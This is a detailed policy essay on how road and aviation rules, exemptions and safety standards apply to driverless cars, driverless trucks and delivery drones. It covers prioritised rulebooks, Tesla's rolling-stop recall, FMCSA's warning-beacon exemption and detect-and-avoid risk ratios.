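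A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked. If it doesn't rank keeping clearance against staying behind the line, neither squeezing past nor crossing the line ranks above the other. Both still rank above waiting, and the developer may choose between them. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a regulator could set only the priorities that matter to the public. But a regulator who forgot to rank two important rules would give developers the same freedom by accident.

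Censi and colleagues think that human safety should clearly rank first among a driverless car's priorities, but that the order of the rest is open to debate. They want national or global regulations, based on public discussion, to set the priorities for safety and liability, and manufacturers to set the rest. Their cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including a rule against scaring farm animals.

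Ranking rules, unlike using a goal function, lets a tiny difference on the top rule override all the lower ones. In the truck example, the collision scores were exactly zero, but on a real road every manoeuvre carries some risk. If crossing the line has a two-in-a-billion chance of a collision and waiting has a one-in-a-billion chance, the car will wait. It could then stay there until someone tows the truck away. Developers can treat risks below some threshold as zero, but someone has to choose the threshold.

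A ranking can also favour the company over the people in the crash. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved the car into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. The car stayed in its lane when the rulebook ranked collisions that were its own fault as worse, and it hit the vehicle there, which was driving the wrong way. That choice would have reduced the company's liability but made the crash harder. Public regulation of this part of the ranking therefore seems essential.

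Adding a new law to a car's rulebook could change decisions that engineers have already tested. Censi and colleagues show that a developer can safely add a rule at the bottom, where it only breaks ties, but a new law protecting cyclists, for instance, would belong near the top.

Manas and colleagues describe rulebooks as a way of choosing the lesser evil, but even a good ranking depends on the car identifying the situation correctly. A truck waiting in a queue at a red light can look much like a stalled one. If the software classifies it as stalled, the car will follow the rulebook and cross the double line to overtake the whole queue.

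### When the law excuses a violation

A driver can have a good reason for breaking a rule and still have no legal defence. English law has a defence called duress of circumstances for people who break the law to avoid death or serious injury. In 1986, for example, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a driver named Willer, who had driven on a pavement to escape a gang that was threatening him. In such cases, the court asks whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same.

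This question fits software poorly. A car feels no fear, and an engineer decided at a desk, perhaps a year earlier, that it may mount pavements. The American necessity defence fits somewhat better. The Model Penal Code, a model law that has influenced many states, requires comparing the harm a person tried to avoid with the harm the law was meant to prevent. A company could present its calculations as evidence. But the defence is limited for people who carelessly created the emergency, so a car that had followed too closely might not qualify. Neither defence would help a car that crosses a double line because its passenger is late.

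Lawmakers can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing exceptions into the rules, as Queensland has done for drivers who make way for ambulances. In Britain, drivers may cross a solid double white line, if it is safe, to pass a stationary vehicle or overtake a cyclist going 10 miles per hour or less. Many American states let drivers cross the centre line to get around an obstruction if they yield to oncoming traffic. With such an exception, the car can pass the stalled truck without breaking a rule, and its rulebook only has to describe the law more accurately.

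Some exceptions are less precise. Section 34 of the UK's Road Traffic Act 1988, which restricts driving off the road and on footpaths, excuses a driver who did so to save a life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency". Reed and colleagues note that there is very little case law on what this covers. A programmer cannot tell from the section whether letting an ambulance pass would qualify. Lawmakers could specify that it does, provided the car stays below a set speed and the pavement is empty. The same exception could apply to human drivers, who face the same uncertainty.

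A manufacturer risks civil as well as criminal liability. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can count as negligence without further proof. According to the Michigan post, a manufacturer could be liable for a crash because its car went 1 mile per hour over the limit to merge. However, courts can excuse a violation when obeying the law would have been more dangerous. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), two people were walking along a New York highway on the side that the law forbade, because traffic on the other side was much heavier. A car hit them, and the state's highest court held that their violation did not automatically make them negligent. A manufacturer could make a similar argument, but it would need evidence that staying within the limit was more dangerous.

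The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead judges the vehicle's driving as a whole. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions. A car that mounts the pavement for an ambulance once in 100,000 miles might pass this test, while one that speeds on every trip should fail. A vehicle can therefore pass despite rare violations, but passing does not make any of those violations lawful.

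The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must prepare. The principles must aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. They would be a suitable place to specify which rules a car may break to prevent harm. If they set only a general safety standard, companies would make that choice.

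### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla once programmed a traffic violation that had little to do with avoiding harm. From October 2020, test versions of its "Full Self-Driving" software could roll at up to 5.6 miles per hour through junctions with stop signs on every side. The software did this only if visibility was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Owners could choose a driving profile called "Assertive", and Tesla warned in the profile's description that the car might perform rolling stops.

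The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration discussed the feature with Tesla in January 2022, and Tesla agreed to recall nearly 54,000 cars. It removed the feature with a software update. The regulator was concerned that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue.

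Tesla's conditions for rolling through a stop sign resemble a careful driver's reasoning, and many people do it in worse conditions. But the feature saved only a second or two, so no necessity defence would have applied. Its safety also depended on the software noticing every cyclist, and stopping would have given both the software and the human supervisor more time to notice one. The system was at level 2, so the person behind the wheel remained legally responsible for a violation Tesla had designed.

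If cars with sensors covering every direction at once don't need to stop fully at stop signs, a developer can ask the legislature to change the rule. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982. A state could give driverless cars the same permission at junctions with good visibility, once tests show that they detect pedestrians and cyclists reliably enough. Human drivers waiting at the junction would then know that the car might not stop.

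## Exemptions from rules that need a person on board

When a truck breaks down on an American highway, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out reflective triangles or flares. A driverless truck can switch on its own lights, but it has nobody on board to set out the triangles. It therefore breaks the rule whenever it is stuck on the shoulder, however good its software is, whereas a car that crosses a double line to pass an obstacle could have waited instead.

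Lawmakers can rewrite a rule that requires a person on board, but this may take years. In the meantime, a government agency can grant an exemption, which is permission not to follow the rule, usually for a limited time and under certain conditions.

### How an exemption works

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, can grant an exemption only if the roads would probably be at least as safe with it as without it. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes the procedure. A company must name the rule, explain why it needs the exemption and for how long, analyse the effect on safety, and describe what it will do instead. The agency publishes the application and invites comments. It then either grants the exemption, with conditions, or refuses and gives its reasons. An exemption lasts up to five years and is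 renewable, and a company that can address the reasons for a refusal may apply again.

To propose a substitute, the company has to work out what the rule is for. Triangles warn approaching drivers early enough to slow down or move over. If the truck has stopped just past a bend or the top of a hill, its driver must place a triangle up to 500 feet back, where others will see it before they see the truck. At 65 miles per hour, 500 feet gives them about five seconds.

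The agency also has to decide whether to compare the substitute with triangles used perfectly or with triangles as people actually use them. A triangle in the right place may be easier to see than a light on the truck, but some drivers set their triangles out late, and the wind can knock them over. A light that always works could therefore be safer than triangles in practice, even if it is less safe than triangles used perfectly.

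### Why the agency refused in 2024

In 2023, Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, asked FMCSA to let level 4 trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead of triangles. They argued that the alternatives would cost too much. One alternative would be to station crews along each route. At 60 miles per hour, a crew could reach trucks up to 10 miles away in either direction within ten minutes, so the roughly 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would need at least a dozen crews, on duty whenever the trucks were running.

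FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024, partly because the application was vague. It proposed at least one light facing each way, somewhere above the side mirrors, or "any configuration of similar effectiveness". An inspector could hardly have checked whether a truck complied. The exemption would also have covered every company running level 4 trucks anywhere in the country, and FMCSA rarely exempts a whole industry.

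The companies had submitted two studies from 2022. For Waymo, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track, half in daylight and half at night. Aurora parked a truck beside a Texas interstate and used its sensors to record the reactions of more than 7,000 passing vehicles. It tested beacons for eight minutes and then triangles for eight minutes at each of four types of location, by day and by night. Similar shares of drivers reacted to the two devices.

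The agency pointed to cases where the beacons did worse than the triangles. When the truck stood just after a curve on the test track in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers noticed it with beacons and all 12 did with triangles. In Aurora's study, slightly more drivers reacted to the beacons than to the triangles overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of location and lighting.

These differences are weak evidence against beacons. If the two devices worked equally well and 3 of the 24 drivers at the curve missed the truck, all three would be in the beacon group about 11% of the time by chance. Equally good devices would also often split eight comparisons five to three. But the applicants had to show that beacons were probably as safe, and they could not do that with samples this small.

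A more serious flaw was that neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. The Motor Vehicle Lighting Supplier Safety Institute, which commented on the application, had pointed this out. Drivers may have moved over simply because they saw a large truck on the shoulder. If so, beacons and triangles would score the same even if neither had any effect, and little could be learned from the studies about blind curves, where a triangle comes into view before the truck does.

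The curves in the studies may also have been gentle. FMCSA looked up one of Aurora's locations on a map and found that the speed limit there appeared to be 75 miles per hour. In both studies a person apparently switched on the beacons, so the agency had no evidence that the software would do this or of how quickly it would act.

Of the 51 public comments, 25 were in favour, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Opponents included the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, as well as transport unions and safety groups. They worried that hills and trailers would hide the lights, that an electrical fault could disable both the truck and its beacons, and that drivers would stop noticing flashing lights if they saw them everywhere. The companies replied that beacons could draw on two separate power supplies and, unlike triangles,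 would start warning people immediately. This reply deals well with power and speed, but not with the concern that some drivers would be unable to see the cab.

Supporters noted that placing triangles is dangerous for human drivers, who have to walk beside fast traffic, sometimes at night. The agency agreed that beacons might protect drivers but gave this little weight, because the companies had asked for an exemption only for trucks without a driver or with one on board for testing.

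### A year of three-month waivers

Aurora challenged the refusal in court in January 2025. That October, under a new administration, the Department of Transportation allowed the company to use beacons, and Aurora announced in *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) that it would drop its case. The department granted a waiver, which must meet the same safety test as an exemption but can last no more than three months and doesn't require the agency to ask for public comments first. Other companies with level 4 trucks could use the waiver too, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025), and Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, did.

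By law, waivers are meant for "unique" events, and a truck stopping on the shoulder is not one. Yet under the January waiver's terms, FMCSA would keep reissuing it unless a company broke those terms or the agency found a safety problem (FMCSA, 2026). FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) extended the permission until 9 October 2026, a year after it began.

Aurora used the first three months to gather evidence for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), published in April, reports that 34 Aurora trucks drove more than 500,000 miles in that time. Aurora knew of no fault in the beacons, and none of the trucks was in a collision while stopped with its beacons on. By the time of the notice, no company using the waivers had reported such a crash.

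The mileage is almost irrelevant, because a beacon does nothing while the truck is moving. The beacons were on for just under 10 hours in all, or about 18 minutes per truck. If crashes happen at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of none in 10 hours is e^(−10r). This chance falls to 5% when r is 0.3, so 10 hours without a crash can't rule out a rate of one every 3.3 hours at the usual 95% confidence level. Beacons are surely much safer than that, but 10 hours of use is too little to show it.

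Suppose a stopped truck with triangles is hit once every 10,000 hours. Aurora would need about 30,000 hours without a crash to be confident that beacons are no worse. A fleet of 34 trucks that uses its beacons for a total of 40 hours a year would take 750 years to reach that. Aurora expects to have thousands of trucks within five years, but even 3,400 trucks would take seven and a half years, longer than the exemption it asked for.

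Crash counts are therefore a poor way to test the beacons. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by comparing trucks with beacons, triangles or only hazard lights around a truly blind curve and measuring how early approaching drivers react.

### The exemption of October 2026

FMCSA granted the five-year exemption in October 2026, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). It runs until 7 October 2031, and other companies can use it if they notify the agency and show that they meet the conditions. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the beacons must flash forwards and backwards, reach a set brightness and have backup power. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Companies must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes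 that happen while the beacons are on or should be.

The beacons must come on as soon as possible, and within five minutes. This is half the time a human driver gets to place triangles, but much longer than the fraction of a second a computer needs to switch on a light.

OOIDA objected again that the tests did not cover enough kinds of weather, traffic and road. One public commenter, quoted by the trucking news site CDLLife, warned that drivers might not recognise a stopped truck until they were dangerously close. FMCSA concluded that Aurora's studies and data, together with the new conditions, showed an equivalent level of safety. It also mentioned that nobody would have to walk into traffic, a benefit it had given little weight in 2024.

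The new conditions address the complaint that the devices were vague and hard to monitor. They help much less with blind curves, because a light on the cab still can't be seen around a bend. The agency could have required a truck with a fault to keep going, where possible, until it is clear of bends and hilltops. A driverless truck usually has a detailed map, so it may be better at this than a person driving an unfamiliar road.

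### Steering wheels, pedals and mirrors

US vehicle safety standards apply to manufacturers, and some of the standards were written for cars with a human driver. The standard on car brakes, for example, requires a foot control. In 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told Google that the agency could interpret "driver" in many of the standards as the driving software. Even under that interpretation, Google would need an exemption or a change to the brake standard to leave out the foot control.

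NHTSA can exempt a vehicle from particular standards on several grounds, including that the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that meets them all. In 2020, it granted the company Nuro an exemption for a small, slow delivery vehicle that had no mirrors or ordinary windscreen because it carried no people.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first maintained that the vehicle met federal safety standards. In August 2025, NHTSA granted it an exemption for demonstrations, under which it could not charge for rides. NHTSA granted a commercial exemption in the summer of 2026, the first for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

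Removing a truck's mirrors is easier to justify than removing its warning triangles. Mirrors serve only the driver, and cameras can replace them. Triangles warn other drivers, whose eyesight and reactions are the same whether a person or software drives the truck. Any substitute must therefore work for those approaching drivers, and testing the driving software cannot show that it does.

Some controls that driving software doesn't need are still useful to people. Zoox's software has no use for a steering wheel, but a police officer could use one to move a broken-down car out of an ambulance's way. An agency that looked only at how well the software drives would overlook this. Regulators could require another way to move the car, such as a towing point or controls that emergency crews can plug in.

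Exemptions from vehicle standards have traditionally covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. This is enough to start a robotaxi service but not to sell cars to the public, so manufacturers have a strong reason to want the standards themselves changed. NHTSA began changing them in 2022, when it rewrote its crash protection standards to cover vehicles without a steering wheel. In September 2025, it announced plans to revise the standards on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and lights.

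Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that in October 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping requirements for manual controls that driverless vehicles do not need. The same proposal would allow special lights to show that a vehicle is driving itself. Dropping the requirements would adapt an old rule, while allowing the lights would add a small separate rule for AI agents, since a human driver would have no use for them.

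### What a delivery drone must carry

In the United States, companies have needed an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to deliver packages for others by drone beyond the pilot's sight. Wing obtained the first one for a drone company in 2019. The rules for these certificates were written for small airlines and charter flights, and they require operators to carry the flight manual on board. Nobody is on board a drone to read the manual, and its weight would shorten the drone's range.

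The manual is kept on board so that the pilot can consult it. A remote pilot can do this if the manual is on the ground, so the equivalence test is easy to meet. The FAA didn't always need an exemption for such cases. In 2014, its lawyers concluded that certain documents required on board could be kept at the control station. Such an interpretation is faster than an exemption and applies to everyone, but it stretches the meaning of "on board", and a court might not accept it for something more important than documents.

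Exemptions from the fuel rule are harder to judge. In good visibility by day, an aeroplane must take off with enough fuel to reach its destination and then fly for another 30 minutes. Many delivery drones would need a battery twice as large to do this. In early exemptions for commercial drones, the FAA accepted a reserve of five minutes, or more if the manufacturer recommended it. The reserve gives a pilot time to find another runway, but a small drone can land in a car park. It still needs an empty place to land, so five minutes may be enough over farmland but too little over a crowded city centre.

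Delivery companies have also needed waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight, which are harder to justify because nobody is watching for other aircraft.

### From exemption to rule

Drones also show how exemptions can turn into a rule. Before August 2016, nearly every American business that wanted to fly a drone, even to photograph a house, needed its own exemption. The FAA granted more than 5,000, many with almost the same conditions. It then issued a general rule for small drones flying within the operator's sight, so most of these businesses no longer needed an exemption.

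FMCSA did something similar in 2022. After exempting several companies from its limits on where cameras and sensors could be mounted on the windscreen, it enlarged the permitted area for all trucks. But repeated exemptions do not always lead to a new rule. In 2019, the agency let one tank-truck company use a pulsating brake light, although its rules require steady ones. Seven years later it was still granting exemptions for such lights, including a five-year one described in *FMCSA approves 5-year exemption to Truck-Lite* (Guthrie, 2026).

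The beacon exemption already works much like a rule. Any company with suitable trucks can use it under the same conditions after notifying the agency. It is still an exemption because it expires in 2031 and companies must keep reporting. By then, the agency may be reluctant to let it expire, because that could force thousands of trucks off the road. The agency should therefore settle the doubts about blind curves while the fleets are small.

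In February 2026, FMCSA removed liquid-burning flares from its list of permitted warning devices but did not add beacons. It could add beacons if better tests show that they work. Aurora has suggested extending the exemption to trucks with human drivers, and the Texas Trucking Association wants the agency to monitor the beacons and consider them for all trucks. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of unions that opposed the 2023 application, argued that the companies should have asked for a rule change instead of an exemption.

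Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the Department of Transportation now plans regulations for driverless trucks. If it allows warning beacons only for driverless trucks, human drivers will still have to walk along the highway to set out warning triangles. A rule that let any truck use beacons or triangles would spare drivers that walk, and driverless trucks would no longer need an exemption.

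## Replacing the pilot's duty to see and avoid

A drone that flies beyond visual line of sight needs a substitute for a pilot's eyes. Section 91.113 of the US aviation regulations, in eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, requires each person operating an aircraft to keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft" whenever the weather permits. A pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The rule for small drones, in eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, requires them to yield to all aircraft and also uses the phrase "unless well clear".

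Neither rule gives a distance or a time. Pilots judge by eye whether they are well clear of other aircraft, but software needs a number. Regulators also need to know how well pilots see and avoid traffic, because they usually compare the machine with a human pilot.

### How well pilots spot other aircraft

Pilots often fail to see a small aircraft that is coming straight at them. Andrews (1984) built a model from flight tests at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It predicted that pilots on a near-collision course would see the other aircraft in time in 80% to 90% of encounters, but that the chance could be below 40% for a small aircraft approaching head-on. These pilots even had help from TCAS, a cockpit system that detects nearby aircraft and alerts the crew.

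Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, updated the model for pilots without such help. The rate at which a pilot spots another aircraft, per second of searching, is roughly:

rate = β × (A / r²) × e^(−3r/R)

Here A is the visible area of the other aircraft, r is its distance, R is the visibility, and β measures how effectively the pilot searches. Halving the distance makes the aircraft look four times as large and also reduces the effect of haze.

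A Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, has a frontal area of about 110 square feet. Suppose it approaches another aircraft head-on at a combined speed of 180 knots, with visibility of 3 nautical miles. Andrews's flight tests gave a β of 17,000 for pilots without alerts. With these values, adding up the formula over the whole approach gives the other pilot about a 48% chance of seeing the Cessna at least 10 seconds before impact. Underhill and colleagues allow 10 seconds for the pilot to react and the aircraft to respond, so in about half of cases the pilot would not start to turn in time.

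Even 48% may be too high. Underhill and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suspected that the crews in real collisions had been less attentive than the pilots in Andrews's tests. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), an FAA-funded university research project, used eye tracking in flight tests with 137 pilots. The less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow part of the sky. Some of the project's simulations used a β of 2,859, which would reduce the chance of seeing the Cessna in time to about 11%.

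### Putting a number on "well clear"

For larger drones, researchers compared several possible definitions of "well clear", partly by the collision risk that each would leave. The FAA and RTCA, an organisation that writes aviation standards, then agreed on one. As *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) explains, two aircraft are no longer well clear when three conditions hold at once:

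- They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- Their heights differ by 450 feet or less.
- The "modified time to approach" is 35 seconds or less.

These values apply away from airports, to other aircraft that broadcast their position. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) notes that some of them change when either condition isn't met, and that the standard, DO-365C, covers drones heavier than 55 pounds that fly under instrument rules.

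The formula for the modified time to approach, τ, comes from TCAS:

τ = (D² − r²) / (r × ṙ)

In this formula, r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and ṙ is the range rate, or how fast that distance changes. The range rate is negative when the aircraft are approaching each other. D is a fixed distance, here 4,000 feet. Once the aircraft are closer than D, the time counts as zero.

Suppose a drone and a crewed aircraft approach head-on at a combined 180 knots, or 304 feet per second. Setting τ to 35 seconds and ṙ to −304 gives a distance of about 12,000 feet, or 2 nautical miles. The drone must therefore act before the two aircraft get that close, about 39 seconds before they would collide.

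Simply dividing distance by closing speed works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 10 knots, the aircraft would be less than 600 feet apart before the time fell to 35 seconds. With D in the formula, the boundary is about 4,300 feet away.

Smaller drones have a simpler definition. RTCA's DO-396 and the 2023 edition of a standard from ASTM, another standards organisation, both define the boundary as a cylinder around the drone with a radius of 2,000 feet, reaching 250 feet above and below it. Riedel explains that the cylinder has no time condition because small drones fly slowly. In a head-on encounter at 180 knots, however, the other aircraft would cover those 2,000 feet in less than 7 seconds.

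The definition of well clear for small drones is changing. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) replaced the 2023 edition and covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots. The plan for the next update, ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), mentions "new probabilistic definitions" of losing well clear, so a fixed cylinder may no longer be the test. For larger drones, a work plan from RTCA (2026) scheduled a new edition of DO-365 for December 2026. The plan states that the new edition will add a class of equipment and does not mention a new definition of well clear.

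Someone had to choose these numbers, as with the safe distance between cars. The European organisation EUROCAE chose a flattened ball that reaches about 3,040 feet horizontally and 500 feet vertically. According to the extract from DO-365C on GlobalSpec, some members of the RTCA committee doubted that their definition was usable and that the system would be as safe as a human pilot. They also worried that they had no formal safety analysis to guide them, and the FAA set up a panel to examine the risks.

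### From sensor to manoeuvre

A detect-and-avoid system first has to sense other aircraft. Some broadcast their position by radio, most often through a system called ADS-B. The drone needs radar or cameras to find the others. Cameras measure direction accurately but distance poorly, while a Doppler radar usually does the opposite.

The software then combines successive detections into a track, which estimates the other aircraft's position and velocity. From the track it predicts the closest point of approach, where the two aircraft will be nearest. It usually assumes that the other aircraft will keep its speed and course. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) warns that this assumption is less reliable at low altitude, where patrol helicopters and paramotors turn often.

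Next, the software decides whether to raise an alert. DO-365C defines a zone in which the system must alert, a zone in which it must not, and a zone between them in which it may. Alerting too early can produce false alarms. A remote pilot who gets too many may start to ignore them, and an unnecessary manoeuvre can itself cause a collision.

Finally, the drone has to move out of the way. The remote pilot of a larger drone flying under instrument rules normally coordinates with air traffic control before changing course, and a separate collision avoidance system acts only as a last resort. An autonomous delivery drone may have only seconds to act. The Amazon drone that Callari and colleagues simulated moves up to 30 metres off its path, flies parallel to the path, and starts to return 20 seconds after the manoeuvre begins.

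It can be dangerous for both aircraft to manoeuvre. In 2002, two airliners were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. A controller told one crew to descend, but the TCAS instructions were for that crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. Riedel reports that two equipped aircraft that don't coordinate are more likely to collide than a pair in which only one manoeuvres.

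The standards for small drones therefore make the drone responsible for avoiding other aircraft. They assume that a pilot cannot see the drone, and they forbid it to broadcast its position by ADS-B. Bright flashing lights on the drone could undermine this plan, because a pilot might see them and turn the wrong way. Relying on the drone alone is a large change from the rule for human pilots, under which both pilots keep watch and either can correct the other's mistake.

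### The risk ratio

Standards judge a detect-and-avoid system by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near collision with the system / chance of a near collision without it

Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the system, then divide the number of near collisions with it by the number without it. A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every near collision, and a ratio above 1 means that it increases their number. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. It estimates that fewer than one in ten of these events are actual collisions.

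The 2020 edition of the ASTM standard requires a risk ratio of 0.30 when a drone meets a crewed aircraft without ADS-B. Human pilots did better in the simulations by Underhill and colleagues, where the pilots of two crewed aircraft could each see and avoid the other. Their risk ratio ranged from 0.004 to 0.24, depending mainly on visibility and how well the pilots searched.

But a small drone is less likely than a crewed aircraft to hit another aircraft that passes nearby. Underhill and colleagues therefore multiply each risk ratio by the chance that a near collision becomes an actual one.

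| Encounter | Risk ratio | Chance that a near collision is a collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crewed aircraft | 0.004 to 0.24 | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.006 |
| Small drone and crewed aircraft | 0.30 | 0.0006 to 0.001 | 0.00018 to 0.0003 |

At 0.0003, the drone is 20 times safer than human pilots in their worst case but three times as dangerous as they are in their best. Underhill and colleagues conclude that drones meeting the standard are at least as safe as human pilots, because their simulation overstates how safe human pilots are. For example, once a simulated pilot sees the other aircraft, the program that chooses the manoeuvre receives that aircraft's exact position and speed. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the drone being small as well as on how well it detects other aircraft.

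ASSURE's researchers also concluded that meeting the required risk ratios is at least as safe as relying on two human pilots to look out for each other. In July 2025, ASTM began reviewing the ratios, and it will consider both studies.

### Simulations and flight tests

In November 2026, Callari and colleagues at Amazon's drone delivery service reported the newest results, from simulations of 10,000 encounters between a delivery drone and crewed aircraft. The simulated detector had the same detection rates and errors as the real one.

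They compared two ways of choosing a direction. The simpler method steers the drone directly away from the point where it expects the other aircraft to pass. The second method allows for errors in the estimated distance. Even if the estimate is wrong, the other aircraft will probably pass close to a geometric plane that contains both flight directions, so the drone leaves that plane by the shortest route, usually up or down. The table shows how many encounters ended in a collision.

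| Other aircraft | No manoeuvre | Steer away from predicted point | Steer away from plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 | 1 |
| Helicopters | 234 | 38 | 16 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 22 | 12 |
| Ultralights | 62 | 20 | 5 |
| All | 980 | 81 | 34 |

The overall risk ratio was 8.3% for the simpler method and 3.5% for the other. Balloons lower both figures because they account for more than half of the collisions that occur when the drone doesn't manoeuvre, and the drone avoided nearly all of them when it did. Without balloons, the ratios are about 19% and 8%. A delivery company's drones are likely to meet more helicopters than balloons, so the ratios for each type of aircraft are more useful than the overall ratio.

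The drone's own manoeuvre caused 9 of the 34 collisions with the better method and 48 of the 81 with the simpler one. In these encounters, the aircraft would have missed each other if the drone had done nothing. The better method needs room to climb or descend. When the researchers halved the vertical room to 15 metres, its risk ratio rose to 12.7%, while the simpler method's was 8.8%. A regulator that approves a method should therefore also require the space it needs.

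None of these ratios can be compared with ASTM's 0.30. For most aircraft types, Callari and colleagues counted a collision only when the other aircraft came within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically, a far smaller space than the one that defines a near mid-air collision. Moving 30 metres (about 100 feet) can turn a collision into a near miss, but it cannot keep a drone 2,000 feet from another aircraft. Callari and colleagues present their system as a last resort for when route planning and other precautions have failed.

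Flight tests cannot easily measure a risk ratio, because a reliable figure requires millions of encounters. Riedel explains that such tests mainly check whether the simulations match reality. Aerospace Testing International describes Reliable Robotics flight tests in which the collision avoidance software ACAS X behaved differently near airports than en route. A system that works well en route may therefore need separate testing near airports. In Virginia, Mosaic ATM spent six days testing detect and avoid based on Remote ID, the signal that drones broadcast to identify themselves. The tests showed that the approach is feasible, but it cannot help a drone detect a crewed aircraft that broadcasts nothing.

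Older tests show how camera-based detection can go wrong. *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts* (2019) used video from 15 flights in which a drone and a Cessna 172 flew on near-collision courses. In one flight, clouds produced a strong false signal shortly after the 100th image, although the Cessna did not appear until the 680th.

### Aircraft that do not broadcast

A drone can receive an ADS-B signal from far away, but Callari and colleagues report that small drones can reliably detect and track aircraft without ADS-B only at less than a kilometre. At a closing speed of 180 knots, an aircraft a kilometre away would cross the 2,000-foot boundary in 4 seconds and hit the drone in about 11. If both were at the same height, the drone would have to climb or descend 250 feet in those 4 seconds to stay well clear. According to Callari and colleagues, a drone generally takes several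 seconds to move even a few tens of metres.

A small drone with such sensors would therefore often lose well clear in a head-on encounter. ASTM's standard allows some of these losses, since it sets a risk ratio for them as well as for near collisions. The drone also compares well with the pilot in the Cessna example, who had at best about an even chance of seeing the other aircraft 10 seconds before impact. Detection at a kilometre may be good enough when judged against human pilots, even though it often fails to keep the drone well clear by the numerical definition.

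The FAA has proposed requiring drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Some commenters objected that the technology is too expensive and unproven, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises the use of population density, which determines how many people a falling drone could hit but is a poor guide to the risk in the air. A crop duster, for example, flies low over fields where hardly anyone lives. CSIS is right that the requirement should depend on where drones are likely to meet aircraft that do not broadcast.

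In October 2026, the FAA awarded $12 million for drone research that includes detect-and-avoid systems (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research*). Better sensors would also help when an aircraft's transmitter stops working. A drone that relies only on broadcasts cannot detect that aircraft, and the aircraft's pilot may not know that the signal has failed. In January 2026, the FAA asked the public whether portable transmitters could warn pilots of such a failure.

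## The proposed US rules for drones flying out of sight

If a drone can't reliably detect aircraft that broadcast nothing, regulators can keep it within sight of a person, require better sensors or make the other pilot keep clear of it. In August 2025, the FAA proposed making the other pilot keep clear in much of the country's low-level airspace. The proposal belongs to Part 108, draft regulations that would let companies fly drones beyond visual line of sight under a standard permit or certificate. Part 108 would also make the company, instead of a certified pilot, responsible for the flights. Earlier US drone law was much closer to the rules for human pilots.

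### From pilot's licence to waiver

At first, the FAA treated commercial drone operators much like other pilots. Its early exemptions required a licence to fly crewed aircraft, according to the news site DRONELIFE, so a photographer who wanted to film a house from 100 feet up needed someone with that licence.

Part 107, the 2016 general rule for drones under 55 pounds, replaced that licence with a certificate for remote pilots, who take a written test but no flight test. It kept one person in charge of each flight. The remote pilot may fly only one drone at a time, must normally keep it in sight and must yield to all other aircraft. In the terms used for cars, Part 107 adapts the human rule, because the pilot is now on the ground but still has a pilot's duties.

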